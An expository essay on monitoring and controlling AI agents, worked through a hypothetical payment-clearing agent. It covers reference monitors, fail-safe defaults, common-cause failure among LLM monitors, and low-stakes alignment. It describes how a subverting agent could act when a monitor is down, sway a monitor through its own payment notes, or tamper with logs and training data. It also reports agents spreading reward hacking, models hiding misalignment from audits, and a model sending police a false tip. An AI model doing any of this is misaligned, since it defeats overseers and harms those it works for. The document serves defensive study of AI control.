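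Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the hardware check switched off. The operating system had to do any checking at those times itself, but Anderson considered its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions far too many to analyze fully, and several teams had already broken into it.

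He was more hopeful about a system that only answered queries, as long as its users couldn't write programs of their own. This helps the firm because its agent needs only a few tools. If the agent could run code it had written, it would have many more ways to reach the bank, and the firm would have to put the check at the connection through which all payment orders leave.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the first requirement "complete mediation" and warn that the check must also work during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. After a crash, for example, the firm's staff might reload the waiting payments straight into the batch without a check. They also warn about reusing the result of an earlier check. If the monitor clears a payment at 3:10 and the agent changes the account number at 3:20, the monitor has not checked the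 new number. The firm should tie each clearance to the exact supplier, account number and amount, and cancel it if any of them changes.

### When the monitor is a language model

A monitor that is itself a language model can cover every action, because an ordinary program can send it every payment. But it can be trusted only in part. The firm can keep the monitor's files where the agent can't change them, but the agent writes some of the text that the monitor reads, such as the note explaining a payment, and can use that text to influence the verdict.

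The third requirement cannot currently be met, because a large language model contains billions of learned numbers and no one knows how to analyze them well enough to show that the model will judge every possible payment correctly. GCOS III was much smaller, and people had written its instructions for purposes they could explain.

Testing can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. Anderson makes this point about "tiger teams", whose job was to attack computer systems, though he knew of no team that had failed to break in.

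The firm probably still wants a language model, since a short program can't judge whether a supplier's letter looks forged. The language model can decide which payments to clear, while a small, ordinary program, the gate, holds each payment until it has a valid clearance. Engineers can inspect the gate line by line and perhaps prove that no payment enters the batch without a clearance, but they can't prove that every clearance is correct. The firm can only measure how often clearances are wrong, and it has to include that error rate in ε, along with any doubt about whether the rate holds against a subverting model.

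### What silence can mean

So far, the firm has let a payment settle unless the monitor raises a signal. At 3:41, the last moment when a signal is useful to the clerk, her screen is empty. Every payment may be harmless, but her screen would also be empty if the monitor were running late or had stopped working an hour ago.

A monitor's delay is easy to overlook because the monitor is still working. If it is 25 minutes behind at 3:41, it has not yet checked the about 83 payments prepared after 3:16, so the clerk cannot conclude anything about them from the lack of a warning.

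How much she can learn from silence depends on how likely silence would be if a payment were diverted. Suppose a working monitor flags 99% of diverted payments and hardly any harmless ones. Silence then cuts the odds that a payment is diverted to about a hundredth of what they were. If the monitor is also down 5% of the time, at random, a diverted payment has about a 6% chance of going unflagged, so silence cuts the odds only to about a seventeenth. If the agent can tell when the monitor is down and diverts payments only then, no diverted payment is ever flagged. She then learns nothing from silence, and the monitor gives the firm no protection against that agent despite its 95% uptime.

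One remedy is to have the monitor report regularly that it is working. The IAEA collects such "state of health" data from its instruments often enough to notice a failure or tampering in time to correct it. If the firm's monitor reports every ten minutes and fails just after a report, nobody can notice the failure for ten minutes, so the firm has to count those minutes in the time to signal.

A regular report shows only that something is sending reports. The firm can learn more by occasionally testing the monitor with a fake diverted payment, as it can with the clerk, but a monitor that passes the test might still fail a minute later.

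### The fail-safe default

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a rule that removes the need to interpret silence, and they credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. By default, a program has no access, and the protection mechanism specifies when it gets access. For the firm, this means a payment stays out of the batch until the monitor explicitly clears it.

The monitor still examines all 200 payments an hour, but it now sends a clearance for each one it finds harmless. If it sends nothing because it is slow, broken or disabled, the payment now waits. The clerk may not know which of these has happened, but no unexamined payment can settle while she finds out.

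This also changes when the signal must arrive. When payments settle by default, a signal that arrives at 3:50 is nine minutes too late for the clerk. Under the fail-safe default, as with any hold, a late verdict only delays the payment, which goes out with the next batch if it is harmless.

Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse it, which people soon notice. A faulty mechanism for excluding bad requests tends to let them through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, a supplier whose payment is stuck will call the firm the next day, but a diverted payment that goes out smoothly prompts no such call.

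The default also makes the firm's security problem easier, because the agent would have to forge a message to gain anything, rather than block one. It is hard to guarantee that a message always gets through, but the monitor can sign each clearance with a secret key, and the gate can reject anything without a valid signature. The firm still has to protect the key, and a genuine clearance can still be wrong.

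The main drawback is that an outage of the monitor now stops the firm's payments. A twenty-minute outage delays about 67 of them. If outages happen every week, somebody will ask for an emergency switch that releases everything, and that switch would bring back the old default at the worst time. An agent that can crash the monitor can also delay payments to honest suppliers at any time. Such delays are tolerable for most bills. But where delay does serious harm, as with an agent that controls a cooling valve, holding every action isn't safe, and the designer has to find a different safe state.

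### Seals and tampering

Nuclear inspectors can't watch every container of material all the time, so they put seals on the containers. A seal is designed to show that someone has opened a container, not to prevent it. According to the IAEA, inspectors have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, as well as the seal itself. Checking only the seal would miss a thief who cut through the back of the container.

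An intact seal is better evidence than silence, because the inspector has something to examine. But the evidence may come late. The IAEA's passive seals have no electronics, so they show tampering only when somebody checks them, sometimes at headquarters. Its active seals continuously monitor a loop, often of fiber-optic cable, and record each opening. The agency can read some of them remotely.

The software equivalent is a log in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, so that anyone who deletes or alters an entry breaks the chain. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of relying on such records instead of prevention. They compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, so that a thief can get in only by visibly damaging the cabinet. In a computer, a clever attacker may be able to undo the damage and erase the record of it. So the firm should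 keep a copy of the latest code where the agent can't reach it. It should also check the chain before settlement, while the clerk can still hold the batch.

She shouldn't assume that a break means theft. The IAEA says the same of anomalies in its seals and cameras, and settles the question by verifying the material itself. It can also "freeze" unverified material until inspectors can measure it. If someone has compromised a security-critical part of an instrument, the agency doesn't draw conclusions from that instrument's data. By the same reasoning, if the firm finds that someone has tampered with its monitor, it should cancel every clearance given since it last knew the monitor was sound.

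Some nuclear sites go further and use something like the firm's gate. The IAEA describes a system that compares readings from its instruments with the operator's declarations. When the two match, the system can notify the operator that a particular step may go ahead, often an irreversible one such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel before long-term storage.

### When two monitors miss the same thing

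The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures where nuclear material is hard to verify again. The firm could similarly require two monitors to clear each payment. If each monitor misses 10% of diverted payments and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But both may miss a payment for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the most widely used way to calculate the effect, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Let *p* be the chance that one monitor misses a diverted payment, and let β be the share of those misses that have a common cause. Then

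chance that both miss ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

If a fifth of the misses share a cause, the first term is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% and the second is 0.08² = 0.64%. Both monitors therefore miss about 2.6% of diverted payments, more than two and a half times the 1% the firm would expect if it assumed independence.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
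| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

In the model, a common cause defeats every monitor at once. If common causes account for 20% of each monitor's misses, the joint miss rate cannot fall below 2%, however many monitors the firm adds. A firm with two monitors lowers the joint miss rate more by halving that share than by buying a third monitor.

To do that, it has to find what the monitors have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors that take readings through the same opening in a pipe, so both fail if solids plug it. Two monitors that read the same forged letter have the same weakness. The firm could instead have one monitor read the paperwork while the other checks the account's owner with the bank.

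For industrial sensors and valves, a checklist in the IEC 61508 standard gives values of β from 1% to 10%, although Rausand and Lundteigen note that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. We have little reason to expect such low values for software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on the same million tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and some tests caused eight programs to fail. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on the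 hard parts of a problem.

Language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and, more worryingly, between more accurate models. The 60% doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so it isn't a value of β. When monitors can only clear or flag a payment, any two that are wrong about the same payment have given the same verdict.

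Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge made correlated errors, with the language models repeating nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

Agreement between monitors is therefore as ambiguous as silence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. The paper finds some of the shared errors by pairing each claim with its opposite. If both models accept "this account belongs to the supplier" and "this account does not belong to the supplier", both have certainly made a mistake. But the test misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

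The fail-safe default deals with one kind of common cause. If both monitors run on the same server and it loses power, the payments wait. But the default does not stop a payment when both monitors accept a forged letter, because both will send a clearance. The 2.6% also does not apply to an agent that has discovered the common cause and can use it every time.

### Misconduct that spreads between agents

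If the firm divides the work among ten copies of the agent, it has good reason to doubt that at most one would misbehave at a time, because cheating can spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent would fail the test or report it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents worked in teams and could see one another's earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

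The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the figures don't measure how often misconduct would start or spread among payment agents.

If it did spread, the clerk could get ten signals at once, and at 19 minutes each they would take her more than three hours.

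A wrong clearance could also cause harm beyond the payment it releases, because the other agents can see what gets through. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat, 20% of the agents still cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record labeled it as accepted. Rejection helped only partly, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. The firm would therefore be wise to hide both cleared and blocked payments from the other agents where their work allows it.

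None of this shows that monitors make the same mistakes. The agents that copied one another were doing the work, not checking it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and one miss by one reviewer can't show whether a second would have missed it too. The cheats were also plainly visible in the code, whereas a subverting agent would try to hide a diversion. The experiments don't show whether a monitor that can read earlier clearances would become more lenient, as the agents did. The firm can avoid that risk by having each monitor judge a payment without seeing other verdicts.

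## What a signal that comes too late is still good for

The manager who reads his warnings at 5:00 is an hour too late to recall the diverted payment, but he still has most of a day to stop the agent before it starts on the next batch.

A late signal can't prevent the harm it reveals, but overseers can use it to correct the model, usually by retraining it. This works only if the losses stay tolerable until the retraining takes effect. The prospect of discovery may also deter the model from acting, if later consequences influence its choices. Overseers may also be able to learn from the damage, and to repair it if it can still be undone or limited.

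### Low-stakes alignment

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which it is enough to correct a model after it misbehaves. He called the problem of aligning a model in this setting low-stakes alignment. The stakes are low if no small number of the model's decisions matters much, so people care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the model starts to misbehave, the overseers penalize that behavior in training, and the model changes before anything irreversibly bad happens.

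In the formal version, the model makes *T* decisions in a row. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected value of the outcome if the model makes decision *y* at step *t* and behaves perfectly from then on. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change this value. Let *k* be the latency, the number of decisions the model makes before training on any one of them takes effect. The goal is for the total value to fall short of a perfectly aligned model's by no more than

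O(ρ*k*√*T*),

which means at most some constant times ρ*k*√*T*. The product ρ*k* is roughly the damage the model can do before retraining catches up with it.

The argument that retraining could achieve this starts with an aligned model that makes every decision and is replaced by the real model one decision at a time. Each replacement loses *U*ₜ(*y*\*) − *U*ₜ(*y*), where *y*\* is the aligned model's decision and *y* the real one's. The total shortfall is the sum of these losses. The overseers can therefore train the model on the decisions that come up, without having to predict the difficult ones. For a well-behaved class of learning problems, mathematicians have proved that the sum grows only in proportion to √*T*. Neural networks fall outside that class, and Christiano argues only informally that something similar should hold for them.

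The payment agent's speed makes this bound weak. Suppose the payment system refuses payments above $10,000, and the firm retrains the agent every night. The agent makes 1,600 payments in an eight-hour day, so *k* is 1,600 and ρ*k* is $16 million. The cap already limits the firm's total loss to ρ*T*, the cap times the number of payments. Ignoring the constant, Christiano's bound is lower than that only once √*T* exceeds *k*, which takes 2.56 million payments, or 1,600 working days. With hourly retraining, it would take 25 working days.

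Low stakes are different from reversibility. Nobody can recall a $20 payment after it settles, but the firm will hardly miss the money.

### When retraining isn't enough

Christiano offered the low-stakes case as an easier problem to solve first, and didn't claim that the real world meets its conditions. One reader objected that the low-stakes assumption rules out a model that interferes with its own training. If an agent could rewrite the firm's training data in an afternoon, doing so would be a high-stakes decision even if it moved no money. Christiano replied that the assumption is about the situation, so a designer can't make it true just by choosing a convenient training method. The assumption fails if the method itself creates high stakes.

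Another reader pointed out that the training signal has to work in every new situation, even if the model doesn't. Suppose suppliers start using a new kind of electronic bill. The agent can learn to handle it from its mistakes, but only if the overseers can already tell a good payment from a bad one.

Christiano worried about a world that gets worse in many small steps, none of which people understand. The invented supplier is an example. If no one discovers that the supplier is fake, the firm can't train on the mistake, however small each payment is.

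Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for such errors. If the training signal allows a share *e* of decisions to be wrong, the bound becomes

O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρ*eT*).

The second term grows with every decision, and more retraining doesn't shrink it. With a $100 cap on payments and one undetected error in 1,000, the term reaches $100,000 after a million payments.

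Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, use the low-stakes idea to sketch how an AI company could argue that a research agent is safe. The agent works in an offline data center, which the company resets after perhaps 12 hours. Training continues throughout. The argument holds only if sabotage takes several bad actions and the agent can't complete that many before the reset.

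The same calculation for the firm shows how much the length of each period matters. Suppose only ten or more diverted payments count as harm, and the agent diverts one payment in 1,000 at random. The chance of harm is less than 1 in 100,000 in a day, but about 28% in a five-day week. The calculation fails if the agent can save up its diversions for a single day. It also fails if the agent can carry a plan across the resets, which Buhl and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

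They don't think anyone could make a strong version of their argument with current techniques. In high-stakes settings, two of its four main claims fail. Continued training can't keep the model honest if its first serious error is already a disaster, and a low error rate isn't sufficient if a single error can cause one. They expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

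### Catching a misaligned model and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 proposal, applies catch-and-correct to the model as a whole. Developers train a model and audit it in many ways at once. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. They keep monitoring after release and return to the same loop if a serious warning appears.

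The proposal's main premise is that if an early human-level system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique can reveal the problem before that harm occurs, though perhaps only after release. A signal may therefore come too late to stop many individual actions and still be useful, as long as it comes in time to stop the one that would cause unrecoverable harm.

No single audit is reliable enough for this, so the proposal is to use about half a dozen largely independent ones. By the proposal's own account, this means mostly giving up on confident, principled arguments for safety. The approach is meant for models with roughly human-level abilities, and Anthropic expects both the audits and the retraining to become less reliable as models surpass people at reasoning.

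Repeating the loop can also select for a model that gets past the audits. Suppose an aligned model always passes and a misaligned model passes 1% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass is misaligned about 1% of the time. But if only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, the first to pass is misaligned about half the time. A long series of failures suggests that aligned models are rare, as in the second case.

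Developers' corrections may make matters worse if they remove the signs of misalignment but not its cause. If a misaligned model's chance of passing the audits rises from 1% to 20%, the first model to pass will be misaligned one time in six, even when half of all attempts produce an aligned model that passes. Anthropic thinks that developers with excellent versions of all the proposed audits might repeat the cycle of auditing and correction thousands of times without much damage. With only two or three audits, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

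Experience since then gives the proposal some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and that the assessment revealed several problems. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, which is easier than catching one that hides its sabotage.

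Some evidence also suggests that corrections can be shallow. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after further alignment training, a model could show almost no misbehavior on standard tests but still misbehave when a request resembled the original bad training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that repeated safety training can fit a model to the tests and may teach it to hide its misalignment. The paper proposes predicting problems from the training data before training starts. Its predictions are better than chance, but it is unclear whether acting on them improves the model's behavior.

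It seems premature to conclude, as one reader of Christiano's post later did, that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of alignment failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. If each round of correction reveals new failures, the process is working, but developers can't yet say how many more rounds they will need.

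### Can a late signal deter a model?

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a rational calculation. A would-be offender compares the gain with the penalty, weighted by the chance of having to pay it. In the simplest version, the offender refrains if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain.

Suppose a dishonest clerk could gain $10,000 by diverting a payment and would keep the money even if the firm found out. If the only check is a random audit with a 4% chance of detecting the diversion, the penalty must exceed $250,000 to deter her. If the suppliers' month-end statements would reveal it 90% of the time, a penalty of about $11,200 is enough. The statements arrive after the payment has settled, so they can't prevent the loss, but they deter her much better than the audit does. Deterrence depends much more on whether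 a signal ever comes than on whether it comes before the deadline.

The condition can't hold for a model that doesn't care what happens after it succeeds. Such a model still has a gain, but its penalty *F* is zero, so *p* × *F* is zero even if detection is certain. The firm can threaten to retrain the model or shut it down, but the threat matters to the model only if retraining or shutdown would interfere with something it wants.

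An agent that wants to keep stealing has future thefts to lose. Suppose it expects to divert $1,000 a day for another 100 days if no one notices. Discovery would cost it $100,000, so certain detection deters it from stealing $50,000 at once but not $150,000. The agent also has less to lose each day. If it learns that the firm will replace it on Friday, almost nothing deters it on Thursday evening. This kind of deterrence is therefore weakest against the largest thefts and against an agent that expects to lose its access anyway.

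Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning to training AI models. They describe a model as having an incentive to do something if training makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the model ever thinks about rewards. Such penalties don't require the model to care about its future, but they are a form of correction. They work by changing the model's behavior over many rounds of training, so they can't train away a theft that it attempts only once.

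Agarwal and colleagues also show that a harsher penalty can weaken oversight. In their model, one AI does the work and another decides how often to audit it, and each responds to its own rewards. When neither has a reason to change its behavior, the auditor checks with probability *G*/*F*, where *F* is the difference between the worker's reward for good work and its reward when the auditor catches bad work. If *G* is 1 and *F* is 10, the auditor checks 10% of the time. A harsher penalty that doubles *F* cuts this to 5%.

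At that point, the rate of misconduct depends only on the auditor's rewards, not on the penalty. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for each catch and loses 1 for each audit and another 1 for each false alarm. The worker then misbehaves 18% of the time under either penalty. If it misbehaved less often, the auditor would lose more from auditing than it gained, and if it misbehaved more often, the auditor would check everything.

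Because this balance isn't stable, Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training proceeds. Their method reduced hallucinations in a small coding model by up to 52%, though this is evidence about unreliable answers rather than deliberate subversion. More simply, the firm can set the number of audits in its protocol and keep to it, even after a year in which the clerk finds nothing.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

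On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) both give these three dates, citing the police.

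The police website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. After discovering the tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. According to The Straits Times, the company also turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. It met with the police on October 8. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

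Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but it was the spam filter that limited the harm, not the late signal. If a detective had acted on the tip in August, a warning in September couldn't have recovered the wasted time or spared an innocent person from questioning. The signal was still useful for stopping the process that had produced the tip and for telling the police to disregard it.

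How useful a late signal is depends on someone keeping records and searching all of them. In August 2026, Anthropic found a case of unauthorized access from January. SecurityWeek reports that the company's first review had missed the batch of records containing it.

To repair the damage, the firm would first ask the bank to freeze the account that received the money. It would also look for every other payment to that account. It can pay the real supplier from its own funds, which moves the supplier's loss to the firm. To learn from the theft, the firm has to find out how the agent changed the account number and close that route before restarting the agent.

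### Reporting deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, though it will presumably have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, cover developers of the most advanced models.

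| Law | Usual deadline | Clock starts when | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's act | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
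| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | – |

The Philadelphia tip probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident under any of these laws, because it hurt no one. If it did count, the nine days from discovery to notification would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. None of the deadlines would have covered the 72 days before the discovery.

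A developer that rarely looks at its logs can meet every reporting deadline and still report an incident months after it happened. Other rules, such as the EU's requirement that providers monitor high-risk systems after sale, have to fill this gap.

A report that comes too late for the developer whose controls failed can still prevent harm elsewhere, because it may reach another developer before a similar model subverts that developer's controls. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it need not have hurt anyone.

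### Which harms can wait for a late signal

Honest mistakes, such as double payments, usually can, because the agent won't choose its next mistake to exploit the delay.

Small thefts can wait too, provided that the firm limits how much the agent can steal before the correction takes effect:

largest loss per day × (days to signal + days to correct) ≤ tolerable loss.

Suppose the payment system's caps limit small diversions to $2,000 a day, and the firm can bear a loss of $50,000. If it checks suppliers' statements every 31 days and needs two days to stop the agent, it could lose $66,000, which is more than it can bear. If it checks them every 14 days, the most it could lose is $32,000, assuming the first check always reveals the theft. If each check has a 20% chance of missing the theft, the loss could reach $60,000 by the time the firm acts on the second check. The firm would then have to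 check more often or lower the caps.

A late signal isn't enough when a single action can cause more than the tolerable loss, as with a $1 million payment or the disclosure of a valuable secret. The firm has to hold these actions. A late signal also isn't enough for thefts that no later check would reveal, such as payments to a convincing invented supplier. The firm can only cap these losses.

The firm also can't rely on a late signal about an action that would disable its ability to make corrections, such as deleting logs or altering training data. An agent that redirects the suppliers' statements to an address it controls hasn't taken any money yet, but the firm should hold that change for approval as strictly as a $1 million payment, because without the statements it may never learn about later thefts.
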